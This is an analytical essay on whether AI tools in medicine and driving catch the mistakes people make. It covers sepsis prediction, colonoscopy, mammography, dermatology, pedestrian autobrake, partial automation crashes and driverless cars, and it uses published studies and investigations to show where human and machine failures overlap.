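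Where the loss falls matters because a person's new mistakes cause joint failures only on cases the machine also gets wrong. If Δh(x) is the rise in a person's failure rate on case x, and the machine stays the same, then:

added joint failure = E[Δh(x)m(x)] = E[Δh]E[m] + cov(Δh,m)

Take the 44 less discriminating readers in the British mammogram trial, and assume again that person and program fail independently within each class of cancers. The program missed 73% of the difficult quarter of the cancers, 18% of the easy ones and 32% overall. Person and program together missed 14.3%. Now suppose the readers' skill declines so that they miss another 6% of all cancers. The consequences depend on which ones:

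| Where the 6-point loss falls | Rise in misses, easy | Rise in misses, difficult | Added joint failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only on easy cancers | 8 points | 0 | 1.1 points |
| Evenly | 6 points | 6 points | 1.9 points |
| Odds of a miss rise by the same factor on all cancers | 5 points | 9 points | 2.3 points |
| Only on difficult cancers | 0 | 24 points | 4.4 points |

If the loss of skill is spread evenly, the share of cancers missed by both the readers and the program rises by 6% × 32%, or 1.9 points. If the whole loss falls on the difficult quarter, the readers' miss rate there has to rise by 24 points to produce the same average loss. The program misses 73% of those cancers, so the share missed by both rises by 0.25 × 24% × 73%, or 4.4 points, more than twice as much. This is an extreme case, since the readers would then miss about 95% of the difficult cancers.

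The rescue rate can be misleading because it can improve even when more cancers are missed by both the readers and the program. If readers lose skill equally on easy and difficult cancers, the rate rises from 43% to 48%, because many of their new mistakes are on easy cancers that the program finds. If they lose skill only on difficult cancers, it drops to 40%.

The 6-point loss is only an illustration, matched to the size of the Polish fall. Budzyń and colleagues measured detection among all patients, including those who had no adenomas to find. If 40% of patients had an adenoma in both periods, a fall from 28.4% to 22.4% would mean that detection among those patients fell from 71% to 56%, a loss of 15 points. An average like this also doesn't show where the loss occurred, so it is compatible with any of the four outcomes in the table.

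## Medical decision support on subtle, early and rare cases

A diagnostic tool helps a patient when it is right about something the doctor would have got wrong. Doctors may miss an illness because its first symptoms are vague, because it barely shows in an image, or because they have never seen it before. A tool's overall accuracy does not show how well it does on these early, subtle or rare cases, so each kind needs its own evidence.

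### Early sepsis and the doctor's own suspicions

In sepsis, an extreme reaction to infection damages the organs. It contributes to about a third of hospital deaths in the United States, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, which makes software for medical records, built a model that uses those records to estimate each patient's risk of sepsis every 20 minutes. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra et al., 2024) tested the model's first version on 77,582 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, 3,766 of which involved sepsis.

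Their main measure was the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient who doesn't, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Scores included | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
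| Whole stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only before that and before doctors ordered tests or treatment for sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The last row covers patients whom doctors had not yet recognised as having sepsis. Sepsis occurred in 4.9% of all stays, so a flag that was right 5% of the time carried almost no information. The figures imply that the model flagged roughly a fifth of all patients and caught a fifth of the sepsis cases, which is no better than flagging patients at random.

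The model did well later in the stay partly because the records reflect doctors' suspicions. A doctor who suspects sepsis may order a blood culture, antibiotics or a test for lactate, which can build up in the blood of very ill patients. Patients with these orders are more likely to have sepsis, so a model trained on the records learns to raise its score when the orders appear. The first version used antibiotics as an input. In 85% of the stays with sepsis, doctors had ordered a test or treatment before the patient met the formal criteria. An alert at that point counts as an early warning in the data even though the doctor already suspects sepsis. If nobody suspects sepsis, no orders raise the score, so the model tends to fail on the same patients as the doctor.

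Another part of the explanation is that hospitals have less data on a patient early in the stay. Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that did not use doctors' orders, and its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. The AUROC of Epic's model fell from 0.62 to 0.47, so more than half of that drop might have happened even if it had not used the orders.

In reply, an Epic spokesperson quoted by Becker's Hospital Review said that hospitals using the model had reported 44% lower odds of death from sepsis and antibiotic treatment about 40 minutes sooner. Responding to an earlier critical study, the company had said the model was meant for patients whose sepsis is harder to recognise. TechTarget reported the company's argument that the model would probably have identified 183 patients in that study who might otherwise have been missed. Counting such patients is the right approach, but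 the count means little without the number of patients whom both the doctors and the model missed.

Trials of sepsis alerts have had mixed results. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a systematic review, describes a randomised trial with 598 emergency patients. An alert combined with an automatic message to a pharmacist cut the median time to antibiotics from 3.0 to 2.3 hours, close to the improvement Epic cites. But *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions* describes a trial in which Scott and colleagues switched on alerts for septic shock at different sites in random order. About 39% of patients received the early treatment with or without the alerts.

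*Real-world impact of a sepsis early detection model integrated into clinical workflow*, a 2026 preprint, reports a much larger benefit. After one health system made Epic's scores visible to clinicians, 1.21% of inpatients died, a third fewer than the expected 1.82%. Sepsis contributes to about a third of hospital deaths, so the alerts would have had to prevent nearly all of those deaths to explain the whole drop. Other differences between the two periods probably caused much of it.

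### A better sepsis model and its blind spot

Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can retrain on their own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. Its AUROC was 0.82 to 0.92, and still 0.80 to 0.90 when only scores from before the doctors' first orders were used. Its correct flags typically came 1.4 to 7.1 hours ahead of the doctors, depending on the health system. The finding that the model only follows doctors' suspicions therefore doesn't apply to this version, but more than 100 organisations were still using the first version in August 2025.

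The new model is weaker on patients who are harder to tell apart. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues ran it silently on 198,494 visits to Mass General Brigham hospitals for *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026). The AUROC was 0.89 overall but only 0.75 among patients admitted from the emergency department. About two-thirds of the visits were by people who went home from the emergency department, and few of them had sepsis. Giving these people low scores raises the overall AUROC but doesn't help a doctor work out which of the seriously ill patients has sepsis. The AUROC also fell to 0.75 when Dutta and colleagues used only scores from before the first lactate order, although removing scores after blood cultures or antibiotics made no difference.

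False alarms are common too. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of the sepsis model that had not been retrained locally. Its AUROC was 0.86 when calculated from each patient's highest score, as in most studies, but 0.62 when calculated from the hourly predictions. The hourly predictions produced about 24 false alerts for every true one, and staff who see so many may start to ignore them.

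These results don't measure how often the model would flag patients whom doctors miss. Wong and colleagues could count a patient as having sepsis only if doctors eventually took a culture and gave antibiotics, so their count leaves out anyone whose sepsis doctors never recognised. Suppose 100 patients have sepsis and doctors never recognise it in 10 of them. A model whose alerts are hidden from doctors flags 60 of the 90 recognised cases and 2 of the other 10. Researchers would conclude that it finds 67% of sepsis cases. It finds only 20% of the unrecognised cases, but researchers couldn't tell this from the records. They would count its two most valuable catches as false alarms, and the eight cases that both it and the doctors missed as correct decisions.

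### Colonoscopy finds more polyps, but mostly small ones

Colonoscopy offers a more direct way to measure misses, because a second examination can reveal polyps that the first overlooked. Soleymanjahi and colleagues pooled 44 randomised trials of AI detection programs, including some in which doctors examined each patient twice. *AI and Polyp Detection During Colonoscopy* (Spadaccini, Menini and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors missed 35.3% of adenomas without AI and 16.1% with it. The programs therefore prevented more than half of the known misses, though this method can't count adenomas that both examinations overlooked.

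Most of the additional growths found with AI are tiny. *Exploring the influence of endoscopist characteristics and artificial intelligence on adenoma detection* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) compared colonoscopies from before and after a Chinese hospital introduced AI, 17,604 in total. The table shows the share of patients in whom doctors found at least one growth of each kind.

| Growth | Before AI | With AI |
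|---|---|---|
| Any adenoma | 27.3% | 29.5% |
| Adenoma of 5 mm or less | 20.1% | 21.8% |
| Adenoma of 10 mm or more | 5.0% | 4.9% |
| Advanced adenoma | 5.7% | 5.6% |
| Sessile serrated lesion | 0.6% | 0.5% |

Only the first two changes were statistically significant. The program may have shown no gain on large adenomas because doctors already overlook few of them. Very small adenomas seldom become cancer, so the improvement in detection overstates the benefit to patients. Spadaccini and colleagues describe an experiment by Sinonquel and colleagues in which a second observer watched the program's marks while the doctor worked without them. The program raised the share of patients with a detected adenoma by only about one percentage point, and the additional detections changed the recommended follow-up in 2.3% of cases.

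Sessile serrated lesions are harder for both doctors and programs to see. They are often flat and pale, with a cap of mucus, and tend to grow in the part of the bowel farthest from where the camera enters. In *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, Saridakis, Mavroudis and Souglakos (2026) attribute the difficulty to these features and estimate that 15% to 30% of bowel cancers develop through the serrated route. Spadaccini and colleagues add that the programs' training data may contain too few of these lesions.

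Reviews that pool the trials reach different conclusions about whether AI helps find these cases. Two of the reviews in the table are network meta-analyses, which also compare the AI programs with one another.

| Analysis | Trials | Patients in whom doctors found serrated lesions |
|---|---|---|
| Soleymanjahi and colleagues | 44 | 21% more with AI |
| Another meta-analysis | 28 | No significant change |
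| Network meta-analysis of 38,986 patients | 48 | 36% more with the program ENDO-AID, 25% more with GI Genius |
| Network meta-analysis of 34,106 patients | 48 | No significant change with any program |

Serrated lesions are uncommon, so finding a few more can determine whether a result is statistically significant. Even the favourable results are modest in absolute terms. If doctors find these lesions in 5% of patients, a relative increase of 21% means about one more patient in a hundred.

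The largest recent study is Dominitz, Gawron and McKee (2026), *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy*, which covers more than 334,000 colonoscopies at US Veterans hospitals. The hospitals that first received GI Genius, a computer-aided detection program, were chosen at random. Doctors there found adenomas in 54.9% of patients, up from 50.7%, while the rate at the other hospitals fell from 51.8% to 51.1%. The improvement was about the same whether doctors had started with low or high detection rates, so even very good doctors were missing adenomas that the program could find.

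But the Veterans hospitals saw no improvement for serrated lesions, according to GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*. The study also had no data on polyp size, so it can't show whether the additional adenomas were small. The British COLO-DETECT trial used the same program and found gains especially for small flat polyps and serrated lesions, MDedge reports. One possible reason for the difference is that the Veterans study recorded whether a hospital had the program, but not whether the doctor used it in each procedure. That would make any benefit look smaller, though it did not hide the gain in adenomas.

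Saridakis and colleagues note that evidence of a benefit is firmer for flat adenomas than for serrated lesions, so flatness alone probably doesn't make the programs fail. If the problem is a shortage of training examples, developers can fix it by collecting more, but that will help less if the lesion looks almost exactly like the surrounding bowel wall.

No randomised trial has yet shown that AI in colonoscopy prevents cancer or deaths. GI & Hepatology News' *AI-assisted colonoscopy linked to higher adenoma detection* (2026) reports a US analysis in which the rate of cancers found between examinations was nearly half the rate under earlier practice. This is encouraging, but factors other than AI may also have changed between the two periods.

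### Faint cancers in mammograms

The older mammogram program in the British trial missed most of the cancers that readers found difficult. Modern programs are much more accurate, but some cancers leave no visible sign on a mammogram. *Evaluation of the Applicability of an Overseas-Trained Artificial Intelligence System for Mammography* (Makita, Murakami and colleagues, 2026) tested a commercial program on mammograms from 338 Japanese patients. The program flagged 100 of the 127 breasts with cancer. In ten of the 127, two radiologists could find no abnormality even when they knew from other tests where the cancer was. Excluding those ten raises the program's detection rate from 79% to 84%, which implies that it flagged only about two of them.

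The other 19 or so cancers it missed were visible to radiologists who knew what to look for. This doesn't show whether a radiologist without that knowledge would have found them on the mammogram, so it can't be used to calculate a rescue rate.

Makita and colleagues also asked 13 doctors to read 40 of the cases, first without the program and then immediately afterwards with it. Their average AUROC was 0.750 alone and 0.756 or 0.761 with AI, depending on the rating scale. Neither improvement was statistically significant, but 40 cases are too few to detect a small one. In one patient with a faint cancer, the program gave a score of 12 out of 100 and marked only one of the two views of the breast. This gave the doctors little help. Several changed their ratings after seeing it, but some became more suspicious of cancer and others less.

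The strongest evidence that AI can help with faint cancers is the Swedish MASAI trial, which randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with or without AI. In the group without AI, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, a program decided whether a mammogram needed one reader or two, and marked suspicious areas. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one is due. These include cancers that both the radiologists and the program missed, and fast-growing ones that appeared after the screening.

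| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The interval cancer rate was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial therefore shows that AI did not raise the rate much, but it does not establish whether AI lowered it. The share of cancers found at screening rose by a statistically significant amount. The rise was similar for women with dense breasts, where tissue can hide a tumour, and women with less dense breasts. The share rose for invasive cancers but not for in-situ cancers, which have not spread into the surrounding tissue.

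The rates imply that screening found about 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it. That is 1.4 more per 1,000, but there were only about 0.2 fewer interval cancers per 1,000. Most of the additional cancers therefore probably would not have surfaced within two years. The next screening might have caught some of them at a later stage, and others might never have caused harm. There were also fewer large interval cancers with AI (38 compared with 48), though Gommers and colleagues present this only as a description.

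Screening with AI did at least as well as screening by two radiologists and reduced the radiologists' workload. The trial didn't record what each radiologist would have decided without AI, so it can't show how often the radiologist and the program missed the same tumour.

### Rare diseases and published puzzles

Language models have done best on difficult cases that someone has already described in words. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) tested doctors and models on 304 diagnostic puzzles from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each started with a short summary and had to ask for every further finding or test result. A Microsoft system built on OpenAI's o3 model diagnosed 80% of the cases correctly, while experienced doctors averaged 20%.

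By these numbers, the rescue rate was at least 75%. The doctors missed 80 of every hundred cases, and even if all the system's mistakes were among those 80, it would have been right on the other 60. No other tool described here comes close to that rate on cases doctors find hard.

The comparison favours the system, though. The doctors were generalists and could not look anything up or consult a colleague, as they would with a difficult case in practice. The journal publishes cases because they are unusual, so the doctors' score is a poor measure of their everyday accuracy. Since every patient in the set had a serious illness, the test can't measure how often the system would suggest a rare disease to somebody with a common one.

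McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models*, tested how well doctors diagnose with help from such a model. On 302 diagnostic puzzles from the same journal, doctors working alone included the correct diagnosis in their list of up to ten possibilities 34% of the time. Doctors who used search engines and other ordinary resources did so 44% of the time, doctors with access to the model 52%, and the model alone 59%. The model helped doctors list many correct diagnoses they would otherwise have missed, but they left some of its correct answers off their lists.

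A written case also removes part of the difficulty, because somebody has already examined the patient, noticed the relevant signs and described them in the correct terms. In a clinic, a doctor who overlooks a faint rash won't mention it to the model, and both will miss the diagnosis even if the model knows the rare disease that causes the rash. Asking for findings one at a time, as in the Microsoft test, makes the task more realistic, but the answers still come from a case that experts have worked out.

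### Skin disease on darker skin

In skin disease, doctors and AI can have the same gap in experience. Inflamed skin often looks red on a pale person but brown or purple on someone with dark skin, and doctors may have trained mostly on pictures of pale skin. In *Disparities in dermatology AI performance on a diverse, curated clinical image set*, Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues (2022) tested three AI systems on 656 images with diagnoses confirmed by biopsy. All three systems, and the dermatologists who looked at the same images, did worse on dark skin and on uncommon diseases.

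Dermatologists often supply the training labels, so such systems may inherit this weakness from them. But further training on the varied, biopsy-confirmed images closed the systems' performance gap between light and dark skin. Evidently the images contained enough information, but the systems had lacked suitable training data.

Doctors can remain less accurate on dark skin even when the AI system advising them is equally accurate across skin tones. In *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones*, Groh, Badri and colleagues (2024) showed images to 389 dermatologists and 459 primary-care doctors. Working alone, the dermatologists were right 38% of the time and the primary-care doctors 19%, and both groups were four percentage points less accurate on dark skin than on light skin. Advice from an AI system designed to perform equally well across skin tones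 made both groups considerably more accurate. But it widened the gap among the primary-care doctors, whose accuracy improved more on light skin.

### Why some tools catch what doctors miss

Whether a tool catches what doctors miss depends largely on why they missed it. A small adenoma may cross the screen while the doctor is looking elsewhere, and a program that checks every frame can detect it. A doctor may not think of a disease they have never seen, and a language model trained on thousands of case reports can suggest it. In both cases, the evidence is available but the doctor hasn't used it. When a mammogram shows no trace of a cancer, neither a person nor a program can find it in that image, though a different kind of test might.

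A tool's usefulness also depends on how much of its information comes through the doctor. Epic's first sepsis model relied partly on orders that doctors place only once they suspect the illness. A colonoscopy program can mark a polyp only if the doctor brings that part of the bowel into view. A language model working from the doctor's notes could repeat the doctor's mistake, but the same model could catch it if it also received the original images, test results and the patient's own account.

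## Driver assistance in darkness, poor visibility and sudden handover

A doctor can usually take a second look at a scan, but a driver may have only a few seconds to notice a hazard and react. What the driver must do depends on the system. *Automatic emergency braking* leaves the driving to the person and brakes only when a crash is close and the driver has braked too little or not at all. *Partial automation* steers and controls the speed, but the driver must watch the road and step in whenever the system makes a mistake. A driverless car has nobody at the wheel to correct its mistakes.

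### Pedestrians on unlit roads

Emergency braking gives an unusually direct measure of the rescue rate because it acts when the driver has failed to. If it prevents a third of the crashes drivers would otherwise have had, its rescue rate is about a third.

The best-known crash study, *Effects of automatic emergency braking systems on pedestrian crash risk* (Cicchino, 2022), comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by American insurers. It examined car models on which pedestrian-detecting brakes were an optional extra, and compared cars with and without the system in two ways. The first used crash rates per insured vehicle. The second used the ratio of pedestrian crashes to a kind of crash that the system can't affect, which allows for differences in how much people drive.

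| Conditions | Pedestrian crashes with the system |
|---|---|
| All | 27% fewer |
| Daylight | 32% fewer |
| Night, lit road | 33% fewer |
| Night, unlit road | No difference found |

The overall figure comes from IIHS's *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes* (2022). The separate figures for daylight and lit roads come from Streetsblog USA (2022), which reports that the analysis covered more than 1,500 crashes.

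The system's apparent benefit probably doesn't come just from careful drivers being more likely to pay for a safety option. Careful driving should reduce crashes on unlit roads too, but the two groups did equally badly there. The system seems to fail on unlit roads because of the lack of light, not because more drivers are tired or drunk at night, since it worked as well on lit roads at night as in daylight. Poor light also makes it harder for people to pick out a pedestrian against the background.

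About three-quarters of pedestrian deaths in the United States occur at night, according to IIHS's *Few vehicles excel in new nighttime test of pedestrian autobrake*. Streetsblog USA reports that 34% of the deaths between 2015 and 2019 happened on unlit roads at night. If pedestrian autobrake prevents about 32% of crashes elsewhere and none on unlit roads, an overall reduction of 27% implies that only about a sixth of crashes happened on unlit roads. Because those roads account for 34% of deaths, the same percentages would reduce deaths by about 21%. This estimate is rough because autobrake may save a life by slowing the car even when it doesn't prevent the crash, but it shows how an average over all crashes can overstate protection against fatal ones.

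IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) suggests that reflective clothing, which helps drivers see pedestrians at night, may hide them from automatic braking systems. The results come from Kidd and Spivey's *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance* (2024), which tested three 2023 cars, a Mazda CX-5, a Honda CR-V and a Subaru Forester. Each car approached an adult-sized mannequin crossing the road at night. The cars travelled at 40 km/h, and the tests varied the lighting and the mannequin's clothes, which included plain black and black with reflective material. IIHS's president, David Harkey, said that "some automakers" needed to adjust their systems, so the problem is not common to all cars.

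An unlit pedestrian in dark clothes is hard for both the driver and the car to detect. Reflective strips make the pedestrian easier for the driver to see but can make them harder for the car to detect. This is less dangerous than both having difficulty, as long as the driver is watching the road. A reflective vest offers a road worker no such protection if the driver is looking at a phone, which is when emergency braking is supposed to help.

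Newer systems do better in the dark. AASHTO Journal's *AAA: Pedestrian Safety Systems for Vehicles Improving* reports that in tests by the motoring organisation AAA, cars avoided none of the night-time collisions in 2019 but 60% in 2025. High-visibility clothing again had mixed effects, ranging from better avoidance to a complete failure to detect the pedestrian. The cars still hit the pedestrian target in 40% of the 2025 night-time tests, and these tests don't measure crash rates on real roads. But the improvement shows that much of the overlap in 2022 came from the sensors and software of the time.

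Regulation has been slow to follow the crash evidence. In March 2022, IIHS and its sister organisation relied on the finding about unlit roads in their *Petition for Rulemaking* (2022), which asked the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), to require emergency braking that works in all light conditions. In 2024, NHTSA adopted a rule that requires all new passenger cars and light trucks, by September 2029, to have emergency braking that can detect pedestrians in daylight and in the dark. The agency expects the rule to save at least 360 lives and prevent at least 24,000 injuries a year.

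An amendment later in 2024 made small corrections and rejected the other changes requested in petitions (*Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, 2024). The 2029 deadline still stood in spring 2026, according to the law firm Nelson Mullins' *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*. NHTSA had planned to add pedestrian braking to its new-car safety assessments for the 2026 model year but postponed this by a year at the industry's request, so buyers will have to wait longer for comparisons between models (Shepardson, 2025). Since the rule covers only new vehicles, older systems that fail in the dark will remain on the road long after 2029.

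### Glare, fog and dust

In poor visibility, the driver of a partially automated car also has to know when the cameras no longer give the system a usable picture. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), which is partial automation despite its name, uses only cameras to detect the road and other traffic. The company began phasing out radar in mid-2021 and added software to detect when conditions had degraded the camera images and warn the driver.

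NHTSA opened an investigation of Tesla's FSD in October 2024, after four crashes in poor visibility. By March 2026 it had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal (*FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*, 2026). In the crashes it reviewed, the warning software did not detect common conditions such as glare, or gave no alert until just before impact. Tesla's records included further crashes in similar conditions, and in each one FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

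Tesla began developing an update to the warning software on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash, which had happened seven months earlier. Tesla concluded from its own analysis that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. NHTSA did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. Tesla has also said that a newer way of processing camera signals, which it calls direct photon counting, eliminates the problem with glare.

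On 18 March 2026 NHTSA moved the investigation to its next stage, an engineering analysis, which covers about 3.2 million vehicles and examines six more recent incidents. The latest step is NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter asking Tesla for more information by 12 August. *Information Request ID EA26002-01* raises the possibility that the drivers did not know that FSD was impaired or that avoiding the hazard was their responsibility. NHTSA asks why a 2024 update changed the warning of degraded performance from red to yellow and removed its chime. It also asks about public statements that might lead drivers to expect too much, including a post by Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, that FSD "can operate in all conditions".

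Glare and fog impair human eyes as well as cameras, so in some of these crashes the driver might have missed the vehicle ahead even without FSD. In others, the driver might have seen it in time if they had been watching or had known that FSD hadn't detected it. The published findings don't show what each driver could see, so we can't tell which crashes were which. A better camera system would help in both kinds of crash, but an earlier warning would help much more in the second.

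The count of nine crashes also doesn't show how risky FSD is in fog. Measuring that risk would require knowing how many miles people drove with FSD in fog, and the crash rate of similar drivers without it. NHTSA has asked Tesla for monthly mileage in each driving mode, but not for a breakdown by weather. The count is probably too low as well, because Tesla said gaps in its data had prevented it from consistently identifying crashes with FSD engaged.

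### Stopped cars at night

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but can't make rules, has published much more detail about two fatal crashes in early 2024. In both, a Ford Mustang Mach-E was using BlueCruise, a partial automation system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain highways. The details below come from NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026).

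| | San Antonio | Philadelphia |
|---|---|---|
| Time of crash | 9:48 p.m. | 3:16 a.m. |
| Speed (limit) | 75 mph (70) | 72 mph (45) |
| Longest clear view of the stopped car | About 12 seconds | About 5 seconds |
| Ford driver | Looking at the navigation screen | Drunk, and probably using a phone |
| Braking or steering to avoid the crash | None | None |
| Deaths | 1 | 2 |

Ford knew that the sensors had trouble with stopped cars. Radar is good at measuring the speed of moving objects but can confuse a stationary car with a sign or a bridge. Braking hard for a bridge on a busy highway is dangerous, so Ford designed the cruise control not to slow down for stationary vehicles at speeds above 65 mph. The owner's manual did not mention this. Emergency braking remained available at any speed, but it needed strong evidence from the radar and camera together. In Philadelphia, the system detected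 the stopped car only 0.4 seconds before impact, about 49 feet away, and its confidence was too low to trigger the brakes. It called for a warning no more than 0.2 seconds before impact. Ford told the investigators it would not expect current systems of this type to respond to a stopped car at night at highway speed.

People also have trouble recognizing stopped cars at night. On a dark road, drivers judge that a car has stopped mainly from how fast its image grows, and they don't expect a stopped car in a traffic lane when the road is almost empty. The NTSB cites a laboratory experiment by Kosovicheva and colleagues in which people watched brief clips of road scenes. When only 1% of the clips contained a hazard, people missed 57% of the hazards, even though the hazards were sudden and obvious. In an earlier experiment, where half the clips contained a hazard, people could reach 80% accuracy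 from clips shorter than half a second.

Yet in both crashes, the driver of another car had just swerved around the same obstacle. One of those drivers then lost control and hit the barriers, so avoiding the stopped cars was not easy, but the NTSB concluded that both Ford drivers had an adequate chance to see the hazard and start to avoid it. It attributed their failure to do so partly to overreliance on the automation, along with distraction and, in Philadelphia, alcohol and speeding. The San Antonio crash therefore looks more like a failure of supervision than a crash that an unassisted driver would also have had. The Philadelphia crash is harder to classify, because a drunk driver looking at a phone might have crashed even without BlueCruise.

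BlueCruise used a camera to check that drivers were watching the road. It gave an alert after a driver had looked away for five continuous seconds, but even a brief glance at the road restarted the count. The San Antonio driver received alerts 29 and 8 seconds before impact. In the last five seconds he looked ahead for about one second in total, and his final glance lasted 0.2 seconds. In Philadelphia, the camera system classed the driver as looking ahead throughout the last five seconds, but she was probably looking at a phone that she held between the steering wheel and the windscreen.

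The NTSB recommended that NHTSA set requirements for driver monitoring, and that Ford keep emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is in use. At the time of the crashes, drivers could turn emergency braking off and still use BlueCruise. The NTSB notes that the new federal braking rule also covers crashes like these two. Its chairwoman sent the recommendations to the transportation secretary in a letter dated 14 April 2026. Ford said it would seriously consider them, according to AutoGuide's *Fatal Ford BlueCruise Crashes Caused By System's Glaring Limitations*. NHTSA upgraded its separate investigation in January 2025 after finding four more collisions with stopped or slow vehicles or other stationary objects. That investigation was still open when AutoGuide reported Ford's response.

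### From alert to control

In a planned handover, the system detects that it has reached a limit and alerts the driver, who looks at the road, works out what is wrong, and brakes or steers. Any of these steps can fail. In the Tesla crashes, the first failure was in detecting the limit. The San Antonio driver received alerts about his attention but none about the stopped car.

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined results from 129 studies. Drivers took about 2.7 seconds on average to make their first response, but averages in individual experiments ranged from less than one second to nearly 20. Drivers reacted more slowly if they were holding a device or doing something that took their eyes off the road. They reacted faster in urgent situations, after an alert they could hear or feel, and if they had already been through a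 takeover in the same experiment. Experiments with repeated takeovers may therefore make drivers look quicker than they would be in their first takeover on a real road.

The car also still has to brake to a stop after the driver first responds. The table adds the distance a car covers in 2.7 seconds to its braking distance on a dry road, assuming firm braking at 0.7 times the acceleration of gravity.

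| Speed | Covered before braking | Covered while braking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 mph | 178 feet | 97 feet | 275 feet |
| 71 mph | 281 feet | 241 feet | 522 feet |

In Philadelphia, the road's curve allowed a clear view of the stopped car from about 524 feet. At 71 mph, a driver with an average response time would have stopped with two feet to spare, but only if the car ahead had not blocked the view. At the posted limit of 45 mph, the same driver would have had almost 250 feet to spare. The warning came when the Ford was about 20 feet away, which would have been too late at either speed.

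Even a driver who is already steering needs time to recover from looking away. The NTSB describes a simulator experiment by Horrey and Wickens in which a hazard appeared about 2.5 seconds from collision, just after the driver looked back at the road. Drivers who had looked at something in the car for less than 1.1 seconds responded in 1.5 seconds on average, and none crashed. Those who had looked away for more than 1.6 seconds took 2 seconds to respond and crashed more often. So an alert that comes after a driver has looked away for five seconds may come too late.

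### When no alert comes

If the system fails without warning the driver, the driver has to notice both the hazard and that the car isn't responding to it. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) tested this on a track. Drivers supervised a car that steered and controlled its speed without a mistake for 30 minutes. The vehicle ahead then moved out of the lane and revealed a stationary car or a rubbish bag, and the automation did not respond. Of the 76 drivers who had to respond, 21 (28%) crashed while looking at the object.

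Reminders to supervise had kept many of these drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel, and the researchers had told drivers about the system's limits, but these drivers still crashed. They apparently saw the object but expected the car to deal with it, and realised too late that it would not. The test track may have made people more trusting than they would be in traffic, so 28% is not an estimate of how often drivers would crash on a highway. But the experiment shows that a camera that tracks a driver's gaze can't detect whether the driver understands that they need to act.

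A reliable car can make this problem worse, because after thousands of uneventful miles a driver has good reason to expect it to slow down for an obstacle, as it always has. Bainbridge's argument about monitoring applies here too, but drivers may be less prepared than plant operators, who have usually had professional training, and may never have read the car's manual.

The evidence from these crashes and experiments concerns attention and expectation rather than loss of driving skill. Half an hour on a test track is too short for drivers to lose their ability to brake. The investigators of the Ford crashes had no measurements of how well either driver drove before using BlueCruise, so they could not tell whether either had lost skill. If drivers resemble the airline pilots Casner and colleagues studied, any loss of skill may show up less in steering than in how quickly they anticipate that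 a car ahead will swerve.

A driver who has stopped paying attention needs better monitoring or a system that keeps them involved in the driving. Practice without automation would do more for a driver who has lost skill, but it might not help an inattentive driver once the automation was back on.

### What a driverless car's average leaves out

Driverless cars avoid the handover problem because they have no driver to hand over to. They also provide the strongest evidence that automation can make driving safer overall. In Waymo's analysis of more than 270 million miles driven without anyone at the wheel up to June 2026, its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026).

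This difference is so large that an ordinary error in the comparison is unlikely to explain all of it. Some advantage is expected, because a computer doesn't drink or look at a phone, so it avoids the failures that contributed to both Ford crashes. The human average includes drunk and distracted drivers, so the advantage over a sober, attentive driver is probably smaller.

In November 2026, California barred Waymo's cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure. One tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no collisions or injuries. It paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, but its cars continued to run on city streets.

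Most people can easily recognise that a road with police cars across it is closed. If the arrangement was unlike those in the software's training data, it was new to the software without being hard for a person. An attentive driver could have rescued the car, as in the example of the lorry carrying traffic lights. The cars would then make mistakes in different cases from people, which in principle makes a person a good check on the car. A driverless car lacks that check unless someone can step in remotely before it does anything dangerous.

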